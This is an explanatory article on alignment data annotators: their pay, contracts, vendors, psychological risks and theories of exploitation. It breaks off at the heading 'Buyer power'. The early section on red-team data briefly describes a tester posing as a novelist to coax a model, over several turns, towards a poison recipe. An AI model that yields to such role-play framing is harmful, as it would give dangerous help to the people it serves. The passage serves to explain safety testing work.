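# Benefit sharing and consent for the people who supply alignment training data

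## Who supplies alignment training data and on what terms

Alignment training data consists of the human judgments and examples that AI developers use to shape how a trained model behaves. Developers commission this data, whereas people wrote most of the bulk text that a language model first learns from for other purposes. Developers hire people, usually through intermediaries, to compare a model's answers, write better ones or try to provoke bad ones. The results help determine which requests a chatbot refuses and how it words its answers. Most contributors receive a wage or a fee, but ordinary users who rate answers receive nothing.

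People disagree about what developers owe, beyond pay, to those whose judgments shape a model. Some hold that developers owe nothing more, so long as the pay is fair and labour rights protect the workers. Others hold that suppliers should have a share of the profits, some influence over how the models behave, or a way to give fuller consent than accepting a platform's terms.

The data comes in three main forms. A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged best. For example, an annotator (anyone paid to produce alignment training data) might read two replies to a teenager's question about a crash diet and mark the one that explains the risks. A demonstration is an example for the model to imitate, such as a letter of condolence that an annotator writes from scratch. Demonstrations can also be physical. The *Contractor Terms of Use* of HumanSignal, which runs an annotation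 platform, list robotic arms among the tools a worker may have to operate. Red-team data records deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A tester might pose as a novelist and coax the model over several turns towards a working recipe for poison. The developer keeps the transcript to train the model or to test the next version.

### From one label to a trained model

Preference labels shape a model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne divides the process into four steps, which the crash-diet question can illustrate.

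First, annotators see the two replies, A and B, and choose. Suppose that three people judge the pair and two prefer A. The developer then has to combine their judgments, and under majority rule the pair enters the dataset as a win for A. In the third step engineers fit a scoring model, usually called a reward model, which gives any answer a number. The standard way to connect those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

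$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the formula depends only on the gap between them. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Fitting adjusts the scoring model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. In the first example, a label for A would move the scores only a little because they already favour A, while a label for B, which the formula gave a 27 per cent chance, would push on the gap nearly three times as hard.

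In the last step, the language model produces new answers, the scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Annotators never see most of these answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train directly on the preference pairs without a separate scoring model, but they need the same labels. Either way, training blends the judgments of the two people who preferred A with those of the other annotators, so no part of the finished model can be identified as theirs. This makes it hard to put a price on one annotator's contribution.

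### Developers, vendors and annotators

Large developers buy annotation work from vendors and rarely hire annotators themselves. Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which employ or contract workers and deliver a service to the client. Others, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms on which large pools of people take on tasks or projects online.

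Margarida Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research non-profit SOMO in March 2026, gives the broadest account of this trade. Silva used press reports, trade union statements and company publications, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 vendors. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though much of the work takes place in poorer countries. The count is a minimum because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. It also includes work outside alignment, such as labelling street scenes for self-driving cars, and does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

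A vendor can also place a subsidiary between itself and its annotators. Kenyan annotators who worked for Remotasks did not know it was a subsidiary of Scale AI when journalists from The Verge investigated in 2023, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*.

Contracts in the supply chain keep annotators legally distant from developers. Under Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2022) for clients, the workers are Appen's independent contractors and Appen alone is responsible for paying them. HumanSignal's workers agree that its customers have no liability to them. Developers still have commercial influence over annotators. Silva found vendors that drew between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, then worth about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, a year after American annotators on the project had organised and won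 a raise. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the order of events does not prove that the annotators lost the work because of the raise, but it does show how much an annotator's livelihood can depend on a company with which the annotator has no contract.

### Four groups of suppliers

Most research describes low-paid task workers. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, reports that they work mainly in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, on short contracts or micro-contracts and often outside the protection of national labour law. Latin America is another centre. Posada (2026) set out to study data work across the region for *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, and most of the workers he met were in Venezuela. Rich countries have such workers too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, documents low wages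 and unpaid training time in the United States.

Highly paid specialists do similar work under different conditions. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, advertised for a *US-Based Arbitration Lawyer* at $100 an hour and asked for at least ten years of practice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a specialist workforce that includes corporate employees facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with recent advanced degrees who cannot find other jobs. Lower-paid annotators seem to have difficulty moving into this work. Mushro (2025) argues in *From Double to Triple Burden* that platforms reserve better-paid tasks for people with credentials or corporate connections, which keeps most Latin American women in the lowest-paid work. Mushro's survey covered only 30 annotators, and Mushro is affiliated with a vendor, but Mercor's ten-year requirement is a barrier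 regardless of those limitations.

Contributing communities supply something that individual contracts don't cover. A Quechua speaker who judges which of two replies sounds courteous contributes their own labour, but applies a standard of courtesy that belongs to everyone who speaks the language. Buyers already pay different rates for different communities' speech. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can earn over three times as much as recordings of Latin American Spanish. But the community is not a party to the contract, and HumanSignal requires its workers to warrant that they are the "sole and exclusive owner" of everything they submit, which leaves no room for a collective interest.

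The last group is the public. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button produces a rating that a developer can train on. They do this under consumer terms, unpaid and usually without thinking of it as work. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) tracked policy changes through 2025 and found that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training, including people's interactions with AI products. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), by Sasha Luccioni, Abeba Birhane and others, compared the terms of six generative AI services with European consumer law and found failures of good faith and transparency.

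### The mix in 2026

By 2026, the work had shifted towards specialists, and older, cheaper marketplaces looked less secure. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, put the annualised revenue of Mercor, which recruits specialists, at $75 million in February 2025 and $450 million that October. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and helped to invent online task work, closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers could keep using it.

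The other shift was towards feedback from AI, where a language model ranks answers in place of a person. Coyne notes early studies in which this matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at a much lower cost. In constitutional AI, the best-known version, people write a set of principles and a model applies them to each answer. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without preferences because software can check whether the answer is right.

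*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) shows how far one openly documented project could replace human labelling. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained its scoring models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, human annotators produced "gold" labels, and language models produced "silver" ones using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This stage yielded about a million gold and silver pairs in total, so the annotators can have checked at most around 4 per cent of the final set. The second stage used no human labelling. The team's tests still found that human annotation was one of the parts of the method that mattered.

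The distinction between human and machine labels has also become less clear. Liu and colleagues let annotators consult language models as long as a person made the final judgment. Such use can also be unplanned. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, the journalist Tatiana Dias (2026) found that Brazilian workers who rated posts for Meta used ChatGPT to keep up with the pace.

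Outsiders cannot tell how typical the Skywork proportions are, because the leading developers disclose so little about their labelling. Coyne, writing in 2026, still calls RLHF the dominant method. The safest reading is that human labels had become a smaller part of the total but were still needed, and that some had more influence than before. A gold label that guides many machine judgments affects more of the data than a label that enters the dataset once. This could strengthen a claim to share in the value, at least for the few people who supply such labels, but it also means that far fewer people could make the claim.

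### The usual contract

GIZ points out that many task workers have no written terms. Where terms exist on crowdwork platforms, according to Silva's study, the worker is an independent contractor who is paid by the task if the client accepts the result. Silva relied on public reports, so the details have to come from the contracts themselves. Companies publish some of these in full, including HumanSignal's terms and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*. Both are American standard forms for contractors, and an employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi or Dublin will have signed something different.

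Pay depends on approval of the work. On Mechanical Turk, a client may reject a task "for good cause", which cancels the payment, and Amazon takes no responsibility for resolving disputes between worker and client. HumanSignal pays after verifying that the work is accurate and may withhold all or part of the fee. Specialists are more often paid by time. According to Mercor's *Contracts* page, its most common arrangement is hourly pay, tracked by software, but Mercor can propose an amendment mid-project that moves a worker from hourly to per-task pay. Experts who join the vendor iMerit first sign a general agreement that sets no rate and promises no work. Vendors defend such terms as a trade-off for flexibility. Scale AI told SOMO that its contributors choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

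The assignment of rights matters most for benefit sharing. Mechanical Turk treats everything a worker produces as "work made for hire", so the client owns it as soon as the work is performed. Payment comes later and is not guaranteed, and the clause on rejected work does not provide for returning the rights. Amazon may also keep the results to improve its own machine-learning products. HumanSignal's contractors assign their ideas and know-how along with the finished work. If the work depends on something they own and have not assigned, they grant a permanent, royalty-free licence to it that expressly covers training models. It may be doubtful whether anyone can own a click on answer A, but clauses this broad protect the buyer either way. OpenTrain's *Terms of Service* remove the doubt by naming labels, evaluations and rankings as work product.

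Vendors use confidentiality clauses to restrict what workers may tell others, and the way they run projects also limits what workers learn. HumanSignal treats workers' own output as confidential but lets them discuss their own pay and report suspected crimes to the authorities. Dias found that projects were listed under nicknames with no client named, and that Appen barred workers from discussing confidential information in outside chat groups. Whether people can consent to work without knowing its purpose is a question for research ethics as much as for contract law.

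Amazon may close a worker's account without notice and for any reason, and workers it removes for a breach may forfeit their remaining balance. HumanSignal may also end its contract with a worker with or without cause, but it promises to pay for work it has already approved. Workers can leave too, but neither contract lets them withdraw their labels from later training. Leaving can also carry restrictions. Mercor's *Worker Terms of Service* bar people for two years from working for any client Mercor introduced them to, unless Mercor agrees, and require them to negotiate pay only through its platform. HumanSignal places no limit on working for others.

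Workers on both platforms must resolve disputes through individual private arbitration or in small claims court, and they give up the right to join a class action. HumanSignal keeps the proceedings confidential and caps its liability at the fees it paid the worker in the previous twelve months. Amazon caps its liability at what it earned from the worker's use of the site over the same period. For someone paid small amounts per task, either sum is unlikely to justify hiring a lawyer.

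### Three different claims

Neither contract has a clause about how the finished model should behave or what it earns. Critics of such contracts tend to raise all their objections together. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that all workers should know whom they work for and "the profit generated by their work". This is a demand for information rather than a share of the profit, so a developer could meet it in full without paying workers more.

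A claim to value is a claim that suppliers should receive part of the money or other benefits that developers later gain from their contribution. Anyone making this claim has to answer the objection that the fee already bought the contribution outright, as the assignment clause provides.

People who claim a say in a model want influence over how it behaves. Annotators shape that behavior but don't control it. OpenAI's researchers wrote, in a passage Coyne quotes, that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, "to our preferences", and they gave annotators instructions to match. A royalty would not have given the annotators a say in those preferences. People can also claim a say without having done any work on the model. Speakers of a language, for example, might do so if a model represents them badly.

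A claim to informed consent is about whether the person was free to refuse the work and knew who the client was, what the data was for and what risks the task carried. It can succeed where the other claims fail. A lawyer paid $100 an hour may be satisfied with the pay and have no wish to govern a chatbot, but still object on learning which client the work had served. Someone who thinks developers owe only fair wages and labour rights can agree with the lawyer, because it is normal for workers to expect to know whom they work for.

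## What is known about annotators' pay, conditions and risks

Even if developers owe annotators only fair wages and labour rights, it matters whether annotators receive them. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews, lawsuits and press investigations, most of them small. Unions, campaigners and vendors sponsored much of the research, and much of it groups people who produce alignment training data with people who label photographs or moderate social media.

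### Two surveys of American annotators

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Its branch for Alphabet, Google's parent company, ran the study with the campaign group TechEquity. The two groups tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

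The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. Of those surveyed, 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25 per cent relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid. More than a fifth had experienced homelessness because they could not afford housing. Although 85 per cent had to be on call when there were no tasks, only 30 per cent were paid for that time. Some of the published percentages are inconsistent (the shares who worried "often" and "sometimes" add up to 89 per cent, not 86), but the differences are too small to change the overall findings.

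A survey in Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) shows a more comfortable workforce. In October 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of American annotators on Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns, and analysed 914 responses. It found that 84 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share among all American workers. Nearly a quarter had a full-time job elsewhere, and more than half spent under 20 hours a week on annotation. Nine in ten said flexibility had attracted them to the work.

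The two surveys' results differ partly because they reached different workers. Oxford Economics surveyed freelancers on one platform that recruits people for their expertise. CWA's respondents were mostly employees of vendors, and the largest group, part-time employees, had a median wage of $14.60. The independent contractors in CWA's sample, who most resemble Outlier's annotators, had a median of $20.50. Many of CWA's respondents also rated search results, an older and more routine job than judging a chatbot's answers to biology questions.

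Differences in recruitment probably widened the gap. People who follow a union's posts and are angry about their pay have more reason than others to fill in its questionnaire. Random invitations avoid that problem, but the people who reply may still differ from those who don't. For example, an annotator whom Outlier had suspended would have had little reason to answer a survey about the benefits of working there. Oxford Economics did not publish how many people it invited.

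The sponsors also influenced what the researchers asked. Scale AI paid for the Oxford Economics study and was consulted on the questions, which prompted annotators to reflect on their independence and control over their schedules. The published results contain no hourly earnings. CWA, which wants to organise these workers, asked about unpaid waiting, suspensions and homelessness. Each sponsor got a favourable result largely through the choice of questions, without needing to distort the answers.

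The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A degree does not guarantee good pay, and 87 per cent of the Outlier annotators used their earnings to cover living costs. If the work stopped, 16 per cent expected to run down their savings and 13 per cent to take on debt. CWA's respondents valued flexible remote work, and a third reported a disability.

The Oxford Economics figures also imply modest annual earnings. The firm estimated that annotation directly added $2.1 billion to American GDP in 2024, including wages, profits and taxes, and gave about 200,000 people a chance to earn money. Even if the entire $2.1 billion had gone to those people, they would have averaged about $10,500 for the year. This is a rough ceiling based on market-research estimates, but it fits a workforce in which most people annotate part-time. It is a poor guide to hourly pay, which depends on how many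 hours go unpaid.

### What an hourly rate is worth

An annotator's effective rate is total pay divided by all the time the job takes:

$$\text{effective rate} = \text{posted rate} \times \frac{\text{paid hours}}{\text{paid hours} + \text{unpaid hours}}$$

A worker on CWA's median terms of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week would earn $1,740 from a four-week project, however long they spent waiting for tasks.

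| Unpaid time over the four weeks | Total hours | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | $15.00 |
| 3 hours of waiting a week | 128 | $13.59 |
| 8 hours of waiting a week | 148 | $11.76 |
| 8 hours of waiting a week, plus 10 hours of training and tests | 158 | $11.01 |

The waiting times are realistic. Two-thirds of CWA's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. The ten hours of training and tests are an assumption, but 53 per cent of respondents said they received no pay for qualification tests, and 26 per cent said they received none for training (56 per cent among independent contractors).

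Three hours of unpaid waiting a week would push this annotator's effective rate below Missouri's minimum wage, which was $13.75 at the time. Short projects lower the rate further because the annotator has fewer paid hours to offset the training. If the project ended after one week, the rate in the last row would fall to $9.26.

An annotator who can cook or look after a child while waiting for tasks loses less than one who has to watch the screen in case a task appears. The example also counts every hour of work as paid time, but some vendors pay only for the time they expect a task to take. A TELUS worker told CWA that reviewing a video for ten minutes earned five minutes' pay if the estimate was five minutes.

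Few annotators seem to calculate their effective rate of pay. Only 22 of CWA's respondents had ever done so, and about 16 of those 22 believed their rate had dropped below the minimum wage for some period. The sample is too small to support a general estimate, and those who suspected a problem were probably the most likely to check.

### Kenya and the Sama case

The best-known dispute over annotators' pay concerns Sama, an American outsourcing firm with a large office in Nairobi. In 2023 TIME reported that Sama had paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review text for OpenAI (summarised in the Stanford Social Innovation Review). The workers read tens of thousands of passages, some describing murder, rape and child sexual abuse, to train ChatGPT to detect such language and filter it from its answers.

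OpenAI paid Sama about $12 an hour for each worker, of which the worker received about $2, according to WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker*. Sama called its pay fair for the region. Some of the remaining $10 went to managers, offices and equipment. But a developer can pay much more for annotation than the annotator receives, so charging developers more would not necessarily help annotators.

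Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023 and invited outside scrutiny of its remaining work. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores employers out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Fairwork gave Sama no points in its first assessment in 2023, then raised the score to five after Sama made 24 changes or commitments. In a second assessment, Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24, and it lowered the score to three in October 2025.

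Some conditions had improved. Sama had matched contract lengths to project lengths and stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software. During the second assessment, it agreed to count compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions as paid time, after workers said that these could fall outside their paid hours. It also raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, or about $238. Fairwork did not accept this as a living wage because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. On a 45-hour week, the new minimum works out at about $1.22 an hour. TIME's figure was for take-home pay, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the new minimum is not evidence that the lowest-paid workers had become much better off in dollar terms.

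Job security remained poor. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years, and "benched" workers between contracts without wages or benefits. Workers told Fairwork that the fear of benching made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Although Sama had adopted a policy on freedom of association, one worker said that free speech existed "on paper but not in practice".

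Fairwork interviewed 32 workers, about 1% of Sama's East African workforce. Sama refused to allow site visits or a company-wide survey, so the researchers recruited through unions, worker organisations and a public call. They did not aim for a representative sample. Under their scoring rules, a missing point means they lacked evidence of good practice, which does not prove bad practice.

Sama, however, says that a randomised trial by MIT researchers found higher employment and earnings among people who gained access to its training and jobs, in an announcement listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. This and Fairwork's finding could both be true, because a job can leave someone better off than unemployment would and still pay too little to support a family. A trial of this kind compares people who got the opportunity with similar people who did not, whereas Fairwork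 compares wages with the cost of living.

On 16 April 2026, after Meta ended a major contract, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). By November the company was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). The promises Fairwork had obtained over two years depended on Sama alone, and neither Meta nor any later employer had to honour them.

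The research foundation WageIndicator worked with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group in Nairobi, to survey Kenyan data workers while the layoffs were under way. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports the results from 57 volunteers, most of them graduates, with an average age of about 27. In the previous month, women had earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or employer, and men 26,107 (about $200).

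After adjusting for working time, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, so the women's lower totals do not prove that they earned less per hour. Some men had worked 229 paid hours in the month, which would help to explain their higher totals. The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work.

WageIndicator then compared earnings with what it calls a living tariff, which covers a self-employed person's living costs and work expenses such as internet access and electricity. Many respondents earned at least the legal minimum, but only about two in ten men (perhaps half a dozen people) and no women reached the living tariff. Nine in ten respondents feared for their future, though the layoffs may have raised that figure.

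Workers on task platforms can be in an even weaker position. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, a Venezuelan in Colombia who worked for five platforms said she earned between five and 25 US cents a task. AFP also reported that Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI says that pay meets the local minimum wage. Both claims can be true only if such tasks were exceptions, which outsiders cannot check without the company's pay records.

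In *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), which launched the CWA survey, the Alphabet Workers Union argued that American data workers face similar conditions to those in poorer countries. The comparison holds for unpaid time and insecure work, which workers in both places describe in similar terms, but it is misleading on pay. After adjusting for unpaid hours, the American annotator in the example above still earns about nine times Sama's minimum in Kenya, though American living costs are also much higher.

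### Specialist pay

According to AFP, Outlier's listings in October 2025 offered experts in biology, Malay or Spanish-language computer coding $30 to $50 an hour, and a lawyer sought by Mercor could expect $100. Specialists' earnings also depend on how many hours of work they get, how long they spend qualifying and how soon the project ends, none of which can be determined from the advertised rate.

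Specialists can also lose the premium for their expertise. One worker with a PhD told CWA that a vendor had recruited biologists as experts and later gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. Another said that promotion had brought more additional work than money, and that colleagues whom managers had promised raises were among the first to lose their jobs. A vendor can thus pay less for expertise without announcing a rate cut. Mercor can propose switching from hourly to per-task pay in the middle of a project, which creates a similar risk.

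Suspension cuts income more abruptly. A former Outlier worker told CWA that the platform had suspended them for three months without pay, apparently because an automated system had flagged their account. They had no formal way to appeal and returned only because a manager intervened. Across the survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those were not paid during the suspension.

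Pay for red-teaming can depend on how the model behaves. A former Outlier worker also told CWA about projects that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if they failed. Suppose a tester on $30 an hour spends two hours on each of three such tasks and succeeds in two. The tester earns $120 for six hours' work, or $20 an hour. As models become harder to break, the tester's effective rate falls, even though the developer still learns something useful about the model's safety from a failed attack.

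Unpaid time has also led to lawsuits. According to court documents that AFP saw, workers in several American cases accused Scale AI of failing to pay them, wrongly treating them as contractors and exposing them to traumatic material without enough protection. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said that it makes its pay bands clear. Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that a class action in California accuses Scale AI's rival Surge AI of not paying for the extensive training and tests that contractors must complete before starting a project. These are allegations, but they match what CWA's respondents reported about other vendors. Specialists with higher posted rates also complain of unpaid hours, as lower-paid annotators do.

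### Psychological harm

The clinical evidence of harm concerns content moderators, who review posts that may break a social network's rules. Of 144 Sama moderators who were clinically assessed, 81 per cent (about 117) had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. They had watched graphic violence and sexual abuse for hours each day. This is strong evidence of widespread harm among those assessed, but the figure is not a rate for moderators in general, because people with symptoms have more reason to seek an assessment. Kenyan moderators were still pressing Meta over damage to their mental health in November 2026, after Sama's involvement in the work had ended, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026).

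Evidence about annotators relies much more on workers' own reports. The human rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). It did the fieldwork between August and October 2024, and at least 42 interviewees came from firms that worked for Meta, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

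Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* recounts the most quoted result, in which a smaller group of 76 workers described 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety, depression, panic attacks, PTSD and substance dependence. One person can report several incidents, so this does not mean that 79 per cent of the workers were harmed. The total also combines moderators with labellers, so it can't be used to measure the risk of annotation alone.

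Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI all responded to Equidem. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Meta's requirement does not show whether workers could use the support without missing their targets.

Individual accounts show that annotation can expose people to the same kinds of material as moderation. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, told AFP about annotators who had to zoom in on and outline the wounds of dead people, with no mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, another of the group's leaders, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual difficulties.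 He had a second job in which he exchanged sexual messages with strangers while posing as a chatbot, so his account doesn't show how much of the harm came from the labelling rather than the messages or the long hours.

Overwork can harm people who never see disturbing material. Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents found their work mentally exhausting, and those with intense job insecurity were more likely to. A worker who labels street scenes for 16 hours a day may need more secure pay and shorter shifts, and would get little help from counselling or a limit on graphic content.

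CWA's survey has the best figures on protections for annotators in the United States. Employers had asked 70 per cent of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent believed they would lose their jobs if they did not sign. A TELUS worker thought that opting out might leave no tasks to do. 62 per cent said their employer provided no mental health support, and only 1 per cent had a time limit on sensitive work.

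Unlike moderators and labellers, red-teamers help to create harmful exchanges, which means thinking like a person who wants to hurt someone. Workers suing Scale AI said they had to discuss suicide, poisoning and murder with a chatbot. Scale AI told AFP that it always warns workers about such topics, lets them stop whenever they choose and offers them a support hotline.

The right to stop protects workers less when they are paid only for success. On projects that paid nothing for a failed attack, a worker who became distressed after 90 minutes would have had to continue or give up the pay for the whole task. It is unclear whether this arrangement is common.

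The PTSD figures for moderators are not a reliable estimate for red-teamers. Red-teamers often work with text and may have more control over what they see, which could lower the risk, but inventing abuse could be distressing in ways that viewing it is not. CWA and WageIndicator did not report results for red-teamers separately, so their surveys do not show which effect is stronger. For now, the case for protecting red-teamers rests on workers' accounts and on the similarity of some of their material to what moderators see. This evidence is enough to justify precautions but not to estimate how many people are harmed.

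### Why there are no reliable averages

No representative census of annotators appears to exist, and even their number is uncertain. CWA thinks the companies behind the main AI models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers. Oxford Economics counted about 200,000 people in the United States alone, and AFP wrote of millions worldwide. The estimates differ partly because CWA's covers workers who train the largest general-purpose models, while the others cover the whole annotation industry.

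Researchers have no list of annotators from which to draw a random sample, so they have to recruit through a union, a vendor or social media, and each route reaches different people. Information on pay is especially scarce. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* reports a lack of empirical data on what data workers earn, even though their poor conditions are well known.

Nobody knows what share of annotators earn less than a living wage, whether the growth of specialist work has raised typical pay, or how often preference labelling, writing demonstrations or red-teaming causes psychological harm. Existing studies show that particular groups have worked unpaid hours or suffered serious distress. The evidence is not enough to conclude that annotators in general are poor or traumatised, or that most are comfortable professionals earning extra money.

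Vendors could fill much of the gap in earnings data. Many already time tasks to the minute and record every payment, so they could publish median hourly earnings for each country and type of task. They would have to count time spent on training, tests and rejected work, because a median based only on paid hours would hide unpaid work, the problem annotators most often report.

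## When a voluntary paid bargain is exploitative

Exploitation depends on more than the size of a wage, so even complete pay records would not show whether developers exploit annotators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Most philosophers add that the exploiter must gain something, so a manager who insults annotators to nobody's benefit abuses them but does not exploit them.

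Coercion and deception often accompany exploitation, but it can happen without either. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) adopts the view that one person coerces another by threatening to do something they have no right to do. A vendor that keeps a worker's passport until she finishes a batch of labels coerces her. A developer that says it will hire someone else if she refuses its terms usually does not, because it is free to do so. A vendor that advertises translation work and then assigns pictures of torture has deceived its workers. Pay can also be low without exploitation. If one poor student pays another a few coins to check an essay, the fee may be too small to live on, but neither has taken advantage of the other.

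The difficult case is an honest bargain that both sides accept and both gain from. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer made such bargains the centre of his book *Exploitation* (1996). Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, retells one of Wertheimer's examples, a court case about a ship in distress. A tugmaster would throw the ship a rope only for £1,000. The ship's master agreed, then sued and got £800 back. The rescue was worth far more than £1,000 to the ship's owner, so he gained from the bargain. Wertheimer argues that he should have gained more, because the tugmaster owed him a rescue at a reasonable price. Comparing the bargain with no bargain at all would show only that the owner gained, so the right comparison is with a fair bargain.

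### Dividing the gain

Suppose an annotator would accept any wage above $2 an hour, because her next-best job pays that much. The developer would pay up to $30 for her work, and the wage is $3. She is $1 an hour better off than in her other job, and the developer is $27 better off than if it had paid its maximum:

$$\text{total gain} = (30 - 3) + (3 - 2) = 28$$

The total gain is $28 at any wage between $2 and $30, so the wage only affects how it is divided. A wage of $16 would divide it equally. The example leaves out the vendor, which would keep part of the $27.

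Two other cases help test the theories. A physician writes medical answers for $150 an hour in her spare time, and a refugee labels violent images for $4 an hour in a country that bars her from ordinary jobs. All the figures are invented.

| Worker | Would accept | Developer would pay | Wage | Worker's gain | Developer's gain | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | $2 | $30 | $3 | $1 | $27 | 4% |
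| Physician | $140 | $400 | $150 | $10 | $250 | 4% |
| Refugee | $1 | $30 | $4 | $3 | $26 | 10% |

Exploitation does not simply mean receiving a small share of the gain. If it did, the physician would be about as exploited as the annotator, and the refugee would have the best deal of the three, which hardly anyone would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more extreme example, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9 per cent of the gain, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage of her.

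Bargaining theory offers another way to divide the gain, but it has a similar weakness. The mathematician John Nash proposed the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' benefits. If every dollar matters equally to both, the annotator gets $16. But if she is short of food, the first few dollars matter much more to her than later ones. If her benefit rises with the square root of her gain, for example, she gets only $11.33. Her wage is lower because her need makes her readier to settle. Nash's solution also takes her $2 alternative as given, even if an injustice explains why she has nothing better.

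### The price in a competitive market

Wertheimer's own test judges the price, not how the parties divide the gains. A price is not exploitative if well-informed people under no special pressure would reach it in a competitive market. The tugmaster's price fails this test because he had no rival and the ship could not wait. John Locke drew a similar line in the seventeenth century. He thought it unjust to charge a captain in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100, but he allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with plenty, because the higher price was the going rate there.

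The annotator's position may be more like that of the hungry town. Suppose developers have work for 5,000 annotators, and 20,000 people who understand the job would do it for $3 or less. A developer that loses an annotator to a rival can replace her at the same wage, so competition between developers will not raise the wage above $3 and may lower it. On Wertheimer's test, $3 is then not exploitative, even though each developer would have paid $30 if it had to.

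Wertheimer accepted that such a price might still be unjust in a broader sense, but he thought it unreasonable to expect the richer party to repair a society's injustices through a single deal. Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that this leaves aside how well off the two sides are apart from the deal. The philosopher Ruth Sample finds the test too conservative for a similar reason. The competitive price for labour can be very low where most people are desperate, and assuming that workers are better informed would not raise it.

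The physician's $150 is not exploitative if developers compete for doctors and she can compare their offers. It would be if a vendor had hidden from her that others were paying $300. The refugee's $4 is harder to defend than the annotator's $3, because the law bars her from other work and so puts her under a pressure that most workers in the same city don't face. If those workers would want $8 an hour to look at violent images, her $4 reflects her particular weakness, as the price of the anchor did.

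### Buyer power

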